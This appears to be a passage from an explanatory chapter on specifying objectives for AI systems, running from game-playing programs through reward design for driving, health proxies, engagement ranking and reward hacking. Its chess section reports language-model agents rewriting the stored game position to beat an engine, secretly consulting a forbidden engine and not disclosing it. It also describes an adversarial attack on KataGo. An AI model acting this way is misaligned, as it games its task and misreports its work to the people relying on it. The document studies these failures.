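The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. For example, if the player to move went on to win, z is 1, and if the network had predicted 0.2, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

The second term resembles the loss for next-word prediction, except that the target is a set of probabilities instead of one correct word. Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The term is −(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.89. It would fall to its minimum of 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

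The last term is for regularisation, which discourages parameter values that fit the training games closely but may do badly on new positions. It is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, θ, multiplied by a constant, c.

Gradient descent on this loss makes the network better at predicting results and at imitating its own search, but no term directly rewards winning. The program wins because better predictions help the search find better moves. The rules of the game define winning, and they determine both z and the score of any finished game that the search reaches.

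AlphaGo Zero began training with random moves. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, much as human beginners do, and by 19 hours its play showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it as a player within a day, so the result of the game was a better guide to winning than the experts' moves were.

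AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The designers never had to tell these programs what good strategy looks like. The best-known example of a program departing from conventional strategy is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to play a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played one on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players wondered whether the person placing the stones had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game. If the designers had rewarded AlphaGo for following conventional strategy, they would have penalised one of its best moves.

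That version of AlphaGo had first learned to predict human moves, so Move 37 did not come from self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero is a cleaner example because it learned only from self-play. Silver says that it rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own variations, which professionals now study. It also learned about ladders, long chains of forced captures that can cross the whole board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

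### What the rules provide

A designer can leave strategy to the training process because chess and Go have several properties that are easy to take for granted.

- The rules settle every final position. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used Tromp–Taylor scoring, a formal version of the Go rules that gives any arrangement of stones a score. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) note that AlphaGo Zero's games ended after two passes or 722 moves, so every game reached a score eventually. In chess, AlphaZero's designers counted very long games as draws.
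- The rules are a complete simulator. A program can work out exactly what follows from any move without touching a real board. The description of a position has to include some history, such as whether the king has moved (which rules out castling) and how long it has been since the last capture. This history plays the same part as the robot's memory of the first lamp.
- Nothing off the board counts. A win is worth the same whether the play was beautiful or dull, and whether the opponent enjoyed the game or not. A designer who leaves all this out of the objective has left out nothing that affects the result.
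- The player can only make legal moves. AlphaZero's network gives a probability to every move that its format can describe, including illegal ones. The program then sets the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest. If three moves have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the second is illegal, the other two become about 0.71 and 0.29. Knocking over the board is not even in the format.
- Losing costs nothing. A program playing against itself loses with one colour whenever it wins with the other, and it can do this millions of times. A terrible move does no damage beyond the game, and the loss that follows is useful training data.

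Even with these advantages, designers still have to make some choices, such as how much a draw is worth. Go has no draws when the scoring includes a half-point, but chess has many. AlphaZero's objective assigns 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to a draw, so a certain draw is exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing. This is reasonable for a single game. But a player who must win the last round to take a tournament would prefer a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing to a certain draw. AlphaZero would choose the draw, because its objective values the gamble at −0.2 and doesn't take the tournament standings into account.

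### When a win is not the whole goal

Go programs that maximise the probability of winning often give away points when they are ahead. Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by 2 points, and another gives a 97% chance of winning by 20. The result z is +1 for a win of any size, so the program prefers the first move. Near the end of a game it has almost certainly won, it may make moves that a human expert would call mistakes.

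Moves that give up points but still win are fine by the rules of Go, since a win by half a point is still a win. They become a problem when people use the program for something other than winning. For example, a student reviewing a game with it wants to know which moves lost points, even if they did not change the winner.

Handicap games cause a related problem. The weaker player starts with several extra stones, so a program playing the other side may estimate its chance of winning at 1.2% after one move and 1.1% after another, which gives it little basis for choosing between them. Many programs trained with a fixed bonus of 7.5 points for White, to make up for moving second, and could not adapt to the 6.5-point bonus used in some professional games.

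KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu introduced in 2019, addresses the first problem by adding a score term to its objective. A win or loss still counts for most, and the score term adds a smaller amount that increases with KataGo's expected margin and levels off when the margin is large.

If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the two moves in the example above are worth 0.98 and 0.94. If the score term adds 0.05 for a 2-point margin and 0.20 for a 20-point margin (numbers chosen for illustration), the totals become 1.03 and 1.14. The program then chooses the second move, accepting a 2-percentage-point higher risk of losing to win by 18 more points.

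The rules of Go don't determine whether that is a good trade, so Wu had to choose the weight of the score term, just as the programmer in the two-user example had to choose how much each user counted. Wu would not have had to make this choice if the program only needed to win, and people were not also meant to learn from it.

### Two ways to count a Go board

Human players rarely play a game of Go to its formal end. When both think there is nothing left to gain, they pass, agree on which stones are dead (bound to be captured if play continued) and remove them before counting. Tromp–Taylor scoring requires no such agreement. Every stone on the board counts for its owner, and an empty area counts for a player if it borders only that player's stones.

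Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues exploited this difference in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained an opponent that secured a small corner and scattered a few hopeless stones across the rest of the board. When KataGo passed, the opponent passed too, which ended the game. The opponent won more than 99% of games under the formal rules when KataGo played without search.

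In an invented final position on a 361-point board, the attacker holds a 60-point corner. The rest of the board contains 21 stranded attacker stones, 50 KataGo stones and 230 connected empty points. Two human players would remove the stranded stones and score the game 301 to 60 for KataGo. Under the formal count, the stranded stones count for the attacker and the empty points belong to nobody because they border both colours, so the attacker wins 81 to 50.

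Many Go players objected that no human opponent would accept this as a win. The researchers replied that KataGo was playing under formal rules and could have won by capturing the stranded stones before it passed. Both sides are right, because KataGo pursued its objective badly under the formal rules but had won by ordinary human standards, which make the formal result wrong. People had treated the two ways of scoring as equivalent because sensible players get the same result from both, but the researchers trained the attacker specifically to find positions where the results differ.

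The same researchers found another attack that does not depend on scoring. It tricks KataGo into losing a large group of stones that loops around the attacker's, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help. KataGo loses these games under both the rules and its objective. Training on millions of games with a correct objective produced a player that beats every professional at ordinary Go but still has a serious weakness in positions it rarely reached in training.

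### Language models that play chess through a computer

AlphaZero can only move pieces, but a language model working as an agent plays chess by running commands on a computer, which it can also use for other things. The goal of winning is just as clear for the agent, but the legal moves no longer limit what it can do.

In early 2025, Palisade Research asked several language models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its runs, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11%. In some of these runs, the model changed the stored position so that the engine was losing. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to tamper with the game only after the researchers told them that ordinary play would not work.

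Critics objected to the word "hacking", arguing that it suggests getting past security against the owner's clear wishes, while these agents had been asked to win and given free use of the computer. But people who ask someone to win at chess normally mean by playing chess, and rewriting the position is not a move in the game. Tampering therefore fairly clearly failed to meet the intended goal, even though the instructions never mentioned it.

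Valentine (2026) tested newer models in a more ambiguous setting. The agent again played against a strong engine, but it could also consult a chess engine of its own, and doing so counted as cheating. An agent that copies an engine's moves still plays legal chess, so the only rule it could be breaking is one about who should choose the moves. Valentine reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable still "hack" in tests like this one.

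Two groups have since repeated the experiment with different wording. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, changed the sentence saying that the test would measure the agent's ability "to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms", so that it referred instead to the agent's "chess ability with other players". *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) kept the original sentence but added a definition of "your own ability" as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Hoang also tested shorter changes, such as replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning".

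| Experiment | Model | Wording | Runs that used the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Original | 18 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | "Other players" | 3 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 6 of 20 |
| Phan and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1 | "Other players" | 0 of 20 |
| Hoang | GPT-6 Astra | Original | 20 of 20 |
| Hoang | GPT-6 Astra | "Your own ability" defined | 0 of 5 |
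| Hoang | GPT-6 Astra | "Your own reasoning" | 1 of 10 |

These experiments are small. If Astra still used the engine in 45% of games with Hoang's definition, it would go five games without using it about one time in twenty, so that result alone rules out only very frequent use. The follow-up tests strengthen the case, because three other short wordings each led to no engine use in ten games. Hoang had picked them as the most promising of 41 wordings, but ran ten new games with each after picking them.

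None of the new wordings in the table mentions the engine or forbids its use. Phan and colleagues think the original sentence made the agent's task unclear, because no agent can beat a best-in-class engine on its own. Their new sentence also suggests a different kind of opponent, so the experiment can't show which of the two changes mattered. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability, and that failing to guess an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one.

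The scores partly support this reading. Astra won 19 games and drew one with the original wording, but lost all five games with the definition. Only a win earned a point, and using the engine would still have won, so the definition should have made no difference if Astra had simply been maximising its score.

Astra's silence about the engine is harder to interpret. In the 20 games with the original wording, Astra never disclosed in its final message that it had used one. If it thought the engine was allowed, it might have seen no reason to mention it. But someone reading the result of a chess assessment would want to know, and a player who understood that would have said so.

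Ambiguity can't explain every case. Phan and colleagues also ran chess and Go games in which the agent started from a favourable position against another language model, so that winning without help looked possible. The share of games in which agents tried to use an engine ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for xAI's Grok 4.7, with Astra at 25%. In chess games where the instructions ended with "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work", Astra and Fable never used the engine, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did in 73% of games. It is hard to see how an agent could read that sentence as permission to let an engine choose its moves. When the added sentence was "Don't cheat!" instead, Gemini used the engine in 87% of games.

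So the ordinary conventions of a chess test put the engine off limits, but the original wording did not make that explicit, and for Astra the difference mattered a great deal. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, accepts that wording can fix the behaviour but thinks this is little comfort. He compares the agent to a genie that grants wishes only when they are phrased extremely precisely. Hoang could compare 41 wordings because each failure spoiled only a game of chess, and because he already knew which shortcut to look for. Someone who relies on an agent for practical work has to know before asking that it will do what they meant.

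## What makes the objective of a real-world task hard to write down?

The goal of a car journey is harder to specify than the goal of chess, because it involves more than reaching the destination without an accident. Two journeys that both end safely can differ in how long they took, how much fuel they used, how frightened the passengers were and how many cyclists had to swerve. There is no rulebook for converting these differences into a score, so a designer who wants to train a self-driving car has to invent one.

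In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked at how researchers had designed reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Of the ten papers they studied in detail, only one fully described its reward function and training conditions, so Knox and colleagues wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

### One reward function and the crashes it allows

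One of the ten papers describes a simulated car trained to get through a road junction. The car received −0.01 for every 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. These numbers look sensible, since the penalty for delay is small and the penalty for a collision is ten times the reward for success.

To test them, Knox and colleagues compared three trips, ignoring discounting. They assumed that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps.

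| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Staying put until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crash halfway across | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The order is right, but the sizes of the numbers matter too, because a real driver never chooses between a certain success and a certain crash. The choice is between staying put and taking some risk. The break-even probability that gave the banana its utility also works here. If p is the chance of success at which an attempt is worth exactly as much as staying put, then

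−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one collision for every 0.11 km of driving. A car that crashes slightly less often than this earns a higher return than one that never moves.

Knox and colleagues could do such calculations for nine of the ten papers. In seven of them, a car that crashes halfway to its destination gets a higher return than one that stays parked. The reward function published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, as much as it gives for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway returns about 501 and staying parked returns 0. Under the strictest of the nine functions, driving has the same return as staying parked if the car crashes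 once every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine functions came from a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. The papers describe research projects, so we can't draw conclusions from them about the cars now on public roads. Finishing the CARLA route also returns 1,003, so the objective favours finishing safely when the car can do so. The tiny penalty matters when the safe choice involves a trade-off, such as slowing down or waiting.

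The obvious remedy is a larger penalty, but that can make training harder. In the junction example, a designer who wants at least 100,000 safe crossings for every crash needs a collision penalty of about 180,000. A car crashes constantly at the start of training, so with that penalty it would soon learn to stay where it is. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the car improves. They object to leaving it small, because the amount of risk people will accept doesn't depend on how well a particular car can drive.

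### What the designer has to decide

The junction reward covers time, collisions and arrival. Knox and colleagues' list of what matters in driving also includes obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car, including pedestrians and people who breathe the exhaust. Any factor left out of the reward has a weight of zero, so a car trained on the junction reward would brake violently to save a fifth of a second.

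Some of the missing items are hard to measure. If a driver brakes later than a passenger would like, the passenger may briefly wonder whether the driver has seen the car in front. Because the situation was safe all along, that worry won't appear in any record of collisions or distances. The company could survey passengers after each ride, but people report their experiences unreliably and may not want to answer. It could instead record whether they use the service again, though that also depends on the price and whether there is a bus.

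Designers leave out other items because they don't think to mention them. A driving instructor has no reason to tell a learner not to save time by cutting through a playground. Designers who have only taught or watched human drivers are likely to list the mistakes that humans make. Rudner and Toner add that systems may face situations their designers did not foresee, especially when the systems operate on a scale outside human experience.

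Even a term that seems obvious can be wrong when written as a formula. Suppose the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always stops halfway would average 0.5, and so would one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, which never leaves anyone stranded. Rewarding only arrival at the exact address is also wrong, because a stop one street away is nearly as good. The value of a partial trip also depends on the passenger's errand. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses far more from an incomplete trip than someone going there for a snack.

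The designer also has to decide how much each term counts relative to the others. Breaking a traffic law can lead to fines, hours in court or, in serious cases, years in prison, and there is no natural way to add these up. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, and were surprised by how often governments had already done so. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which makes removing a one-in-a-million risk of death worth $11.60. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour (a figure chosen for illustration), the car should accept a delay of up to about 35 minutes to remove that risk. Converting to money makes the trade-off explicit, but someone still has to decide whether a pedestrian's risk should be weighed against a passenger's time at all. The terms can also overlap, as when a penalty for collisions and a penalty for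 repair costs both count the same dented door.

People disagree about these rates. A passenger who is late for a flight wants the taxi to go faster than residents along the route do, and the taxi company, the manufacturer and the regulator have their own interests. Driving customs differ between regions, so one set of weights may not suit every region. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects.

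Official statistics don't settle how to measure a self-driving car's safety. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A nervous safety driver who takes over at the first doubt will prevent some collisions but reduce the distance per disengagement, so the same car can look safer by its collision record and less safe by its disengagement figure.

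Finally, much of the value of a journey depends on how it ends. At ten decisions a second, a half-hour drive contains 18,000 decisions, and arriving safely gives little indication of which ones helped. Discounting makes this worse. Most of the ten papers used a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, which at that rate cuts a reward one minute away to about a quarter of one per cent of its full value. In chess the result also comes late, but a program can lose as many practice games as it needs to. Some effects of driving, such as worn tyres or a passenger who never books again, appear only after the trip, so a reward that stops at the destination can't include them.

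### Contracts have gaps too

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract between an employer and a worker. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the worker should do in every situation that could arise. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this may be unavoidable.

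Suppose a firm hires a chauffeur under a contract that mentions only punctuality and accidents. On the way to a meeting, she stops to help an injured cyclist and arrives late. The contract makes no exception for this, but few employers would complain. If one refused to pay her, a court could read into the contract a term that both sides would have taken for granted. Professional drivers also share an understanding of what the job involves, and an employer who ignored it would find it hard to hire anyone. The contract can be short because people interpret it against this background of law and custom, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a "supporting external structure".

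Reinforcement learning normally has no such background. If the junction car stops for an injured cyclist, it loses 0.01 for every step it waits and gains nothing, so training makes stopping less likely. A court also rules after the event, on the facts of a single case, whereas a reward function must score every case as it happens, including cases the designer never imagined.

Designers can revise the formula. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards said they adjusted the terms or weights until the car drove acceptably. These adjustments catch the worst mistakes, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers. But they also fit the reward to the situations the designers tested, and often to one learning algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final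 version for longer, which gives the car more time to learn to exploit any remaining flaws.

The comparison has limits. Economists study contracts largely because workers have interests of their own, such as avoiding effort, whereas a newly initialised neural network has none. Courts and reputation also influence the chauffeur because she has wages and a career to lose. A robot has neither, so giving it a rulebook of implied terms would not by itself make it follow them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers try to build systems that can replicate how people connect a contract to the customs around it. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about those customs, but in the chess experiments a small change in wording often determined whether an agent acted in line with them.

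### Health costs in place of health needs

When designers can't measure what they want, they often look through existing records for something that usually correlates with it. Many health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra support to people with complex conditions. The ideal target is each patient's future need for care, but need is a matter of judgement, and billing systems already record costs. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, the algorithms often predict future costs instead.

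Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and his care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly has a loss of zero, and it puts the first patient ahead of the second in the queue for help.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found this problem in a widely used algorithm. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on White patients who were about as ill, so the algorithm gave the Black patients lower risk scores. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* recounts that correcting the problem would have raised Black patients' share of the extra support from 17.7% to 46.5%.

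Better training would not have helped, because the algorithm was supposed to predict costs and did so. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is reliable and well measured. The error shows up only when someone compares the scores with a separate measure of illness. The case also differs from the cleaning robot with its rug, because the error came from a gap between cost and need that was already in the records, not from a trick the algorithm discovered.

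Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they warned against assuming the same result elsewhere. The same problem should arise wherever spending depends on access to care as well as illness, though the size of the gap will vary. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version of the algorithm, so the choice of target seems to have caused the gap.

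Rudner and Toner describe a similar case at Amazon, which trained a tool on the résumés of people it had hired and used it to rate job applicants. The tool learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". It is unclear how much Amazon relied on these ratings. Here too, the designers assumed that past decisions recorded what they wanted to know.

### Engagement in place of what users value

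Social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, which includes clicks, replies and time spent on the site. They can easily count these within seconds, so engagement is a convenient substitute for whether people were glad to have seen a post, which is harder to measure. But a ranking system that maximises replies counts angry ones too, so it will favour posts that make people angry if anger gets them to respond.

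Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a timeline that showed the newest tweets first, and asked users what they thought of the tweets. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about their political opponents. Users also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected for them.

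Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if the ranking used people's stated preferences instead. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility, but might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy with side effects, and the researchers recommend balancing the two measures.

The audit covers one platform, and the finding about dissatisfaction concerns political tweets, so users may have liked the algorithm's other choices. Twitter may also have specified its objective correctly. A company that sells advertising may want engagement for its own sake, in which case the ranking did what its owners intended and users lost out. Rudner and Toner only presume that a platform wants engagement without radicalising anyone. An experiment can show that users aren't getting what they say they want, but it can't establish whether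 their wishes or the company's should define the objective.

### Rewards for getting closer

In the health and Twitter cases, designers used a proxy because they could not easily measure the goal. They also use proxies when they can easily measure success but the system almost never achieves it. For example, a car that steers at random will not get across town. If only arrival earns a reward, every early attempt scores zero, and the training procedure has no basis for ranking one attempt above another.

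Designers therefore use reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 driving papers. The designers rewarded cars for overtaking and for keeping their distance, or penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes.

Each of these is usually reasonable advice, but once it is part of the reward, the system pursues it for its own sake. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room. In one highway paper, the car earned 0.5 for each overtaking manoeuvre and lost 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision. If overtaking takes one lane change, 40 manoeuvres offset the penalty for a crash. One racing car earned more near the middle of the track, and its designers noticed that it stayed there even when that was not the fastest line.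 A car that earns a bonus for moving towards its goal but loses nothing for moving away can collect the bonus for ever by driving in circles, which is a common and more extreme failure.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a function φ, called a potential, that gives every state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

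F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Roughly speaking, the agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and has to give the gain back if it returns.

Suppose a car is three streets from its destination and each step moves it one street. The only true reward is 1 for arriving. If γ is 0.9 and φ is minus the number of streets left, moving from three streets away to two adds 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 to the reward. Moving back to three subtracts 0.7.

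| Route | Shaping rewards, discounted and added | True reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Straight there (3 steps) | 3.00 | 0.81 |
| Forward, back, then straight there (5 steps) | 3.00 | 0.66 |
| Never moving | 3.00 | 0 |

The middle column is the same for every route, so the true reward alone decides which is best. This is not a coincidence. When the shaping rewards are discounted and added up, the potential of every state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. What remains after T steps is

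γᵀφ(final state) − φ(first state)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the first term disappears. If the episode never ends, discounting shrinks that term to zero, as it does for the parked car. The total then depends only on where the car started, which no policy can change. This kind of shaping therefore adds the same amount to the value of every policy and doesn't change which one is best.

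If the designer chooses φ well, the early feedback can make a good route much easier to find. But shaping is only guaranteed to preserve the best policy for the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Osei used a distance-based potential to help the simulated cleaning robot find the dirt and the bin. The shaping preserved the best policy for the sensor reward, so the robot still hid the dirt.

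Shaping with this guarantee was rare in the driving papers. Of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied in detail, none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

### Reward functions written by language models

Writing rewards by hand is slow, so robotics researchers now often ask a language model to write them. In Eureka, a method from 2023, the model reads a description of the task and writes several reward functions as code. The system trains a simulated robot on each one and gives the model the results, which it uses to revise the code for the next round. A later method, URDP, adds a statistical search for good weights for the terms in the reward function.

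In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) counted how often these methods produced bad rewards in 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. They distinguished optimisation collapse, where the reward and success rate both stay near zero throughout training, from specification gaming, where the robot earns a high reward but fails the task.

| Method | Optimisation collapse | Specification gaming |
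|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 21.2% | 10.4% |
| URDP | 12.6% | 4.7% |

Nearly a third of Eureka's reward functions failed in one of two ways. In a task to open a pair of scissors, the language model included a reward for the scissors being open. The robot held them slightly open and collected the reward at every step without finishing the job. In another task, the model rewarded the speed at which two hands lifted a pot. The speed fluctuated so much from moment to moment that the robot learned nothing useful from it.

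Yang and colleagues are promoting a competing method, and they give no such percentages for their own. All the methods used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and a stronger model might do better. The rates are still informative because Eureka and URDP could test and revise their rewards.

Reward functions that a language model writes in a single attempt can be little better than guessing at telling success from failure. Yang and colleagues recorded people operating a real robot by remote control, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each of three tasks, and checked how often a reward function scored a success above a failure. Guessing would be right half the time. The single-attempt reward functions were right 62.5% of the time for picking up a cube, 47.9% for lifting a pot and 51.3% for opening scissors. Yang and colleagues' method, which first learns which physical quantities affect success,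 was right between 94.5% and 99.6% of the time, but learning those quantities took 4,200 training runs in simulation. The comparison tests only how the reward functions rank recorded attempts, since nobody trained the real robot on them.

All of these methods rely on a separate measure of success, such as whether the scissors are open at the end. The language model writes the intermediate rewards, and the method uses the measure of success to identify the bad ones. For driving, people would first have to agree on how to measure success.

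Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well a language model can write an objective from a description. They used Google's Gemini 3 on three simulated problems: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and controlling a group of automated cars on a highway. For each problem, they treated existing reward functions as correct and measured how closely the model's ranking of 500 simulated runs matched theirs. A score of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

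Describing the objective made less difference than one might expect. For an insulin reward that put the patient's health first, the average score was 0.16 with no description and 0.21 with a very detailed one, which another language model wrote with access to the correct code. With only three repetitions of each test, that difference could easily be due to chance.

On the highway task, Gemini's version scored 1.00 with the detailed description when the correct reward was the average speed of the traffic, but 0.17 when the correct reward balanced speed against keeping a safe distance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried having the model compare pairs of imagined outcomes and fitting the weights to its choices, an approach borrowed from methods that learn from human judgements. This raised the insulin score from 0.21 to 0.84, but the score for balancing speed and distance only to 0.20.

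## What happens when a flawed objective is optimised hard?

A reward function that ranks recorded attempts correctly can still fail once a robot trains on it, because training produces behaviour that no recording contains. Most proxies match the intended goal in ordinary cases. Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys, and sicker patients usually cost more to treat. But optimisation selects whatever scores highest, which may be one of the few cases where the proxy is wrong.

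### How searching harder can make the result worse

Imagine 1,000 policies. For 999 of them, the proxy score equals the true value, which is spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last policy exploits a loophole and has a proxy score of 11 and a true value of 0. The overall correlation between proxy score and true value is 0.99, where 1 would be perfect, so a designer who checked a sample would have good reason to trust the proxy.

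Now let a program try policies at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score.

| Policies tried | Chance of trying the loophole | Average proxy score of the policy kept | Average true value of the policy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 11.0 | 0.1 |

A little searching improves the result greatly, but continuing to search eventually ruins it. The proxy score rises throughout the table, so someone who watched only that number would see steady progress. Gradient-based training doesn't draw policies at random, so it may find a loophole much sooner than random search would, as the simulated cleaning robot did with its rug, or never find it at all.

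This is one explanation of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. The same paper describes a circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that picked up radio signals from the oscillators in nearby computers instead of producing its own.

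### The boat race

A well-known case in machine learning comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company's researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used the game to compare learning algorithms.

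The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep hitting three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. With the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell, the boat would have lost the points for a target whenever that target reappeared, so circling would have earned nothing.

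The trick also took skill, because an agent that couldn't time its laps would have found fewer targets in the lagoon and might have scored more by racing. A more skilled agent can therefore do worse in the race, though one game isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

### More capable agents with the same proxy

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic attempt to study what happens when a flawed objective is optimised hard. They wrote nine flawed proxy objectives for four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Some used a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed instead of journey time. Others measured only part of the system,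 such as traffic speed near one junction.

They then trained agents on the proxies, scored the results with a separate "true" reward, and varied the agents' capability in four ways.

| What they increased | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the neural network, by 100 to 10,000 times | All four | True reward fell under five of the nine proxies |
| Length of training | Riverraid | Proxy and true reward rose together, then true reward fell |
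| Precision of the controls | Traffic | Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell |
| Amount of virus testing | Pandemic | Proxy reward stayed about the same and true reward fell slightly |

In four of the five cases in the first row, the true reward dropped sharply once the networks reached a certain size, because the agent had switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing.

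The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a slip road. People want short journeys, but the networks were trained to maximise the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger networks stopped the merging car on the slip road and left it there.

A hypothetical example shows why stopping the merging car scores well. If 20 highway cars travel at 25 metres per second while one car merges at 20, the average speed is 24.8. If the merging car stops and the others speed up to 30, the average rises to 28.6, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

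In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, the proxy and true reward had a clear positive correlation, even where the agent exploited the difference between them. Only the merging task had a negative correlation. As with the 1,000 policies, a good correlation over typical behaviour did not guarantee that the two would agree on the behaviour that training would find.

Sudden drops are also hard to predict. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compared each new policy with a smaller one people had already approved. Each detector had at least one task on which it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

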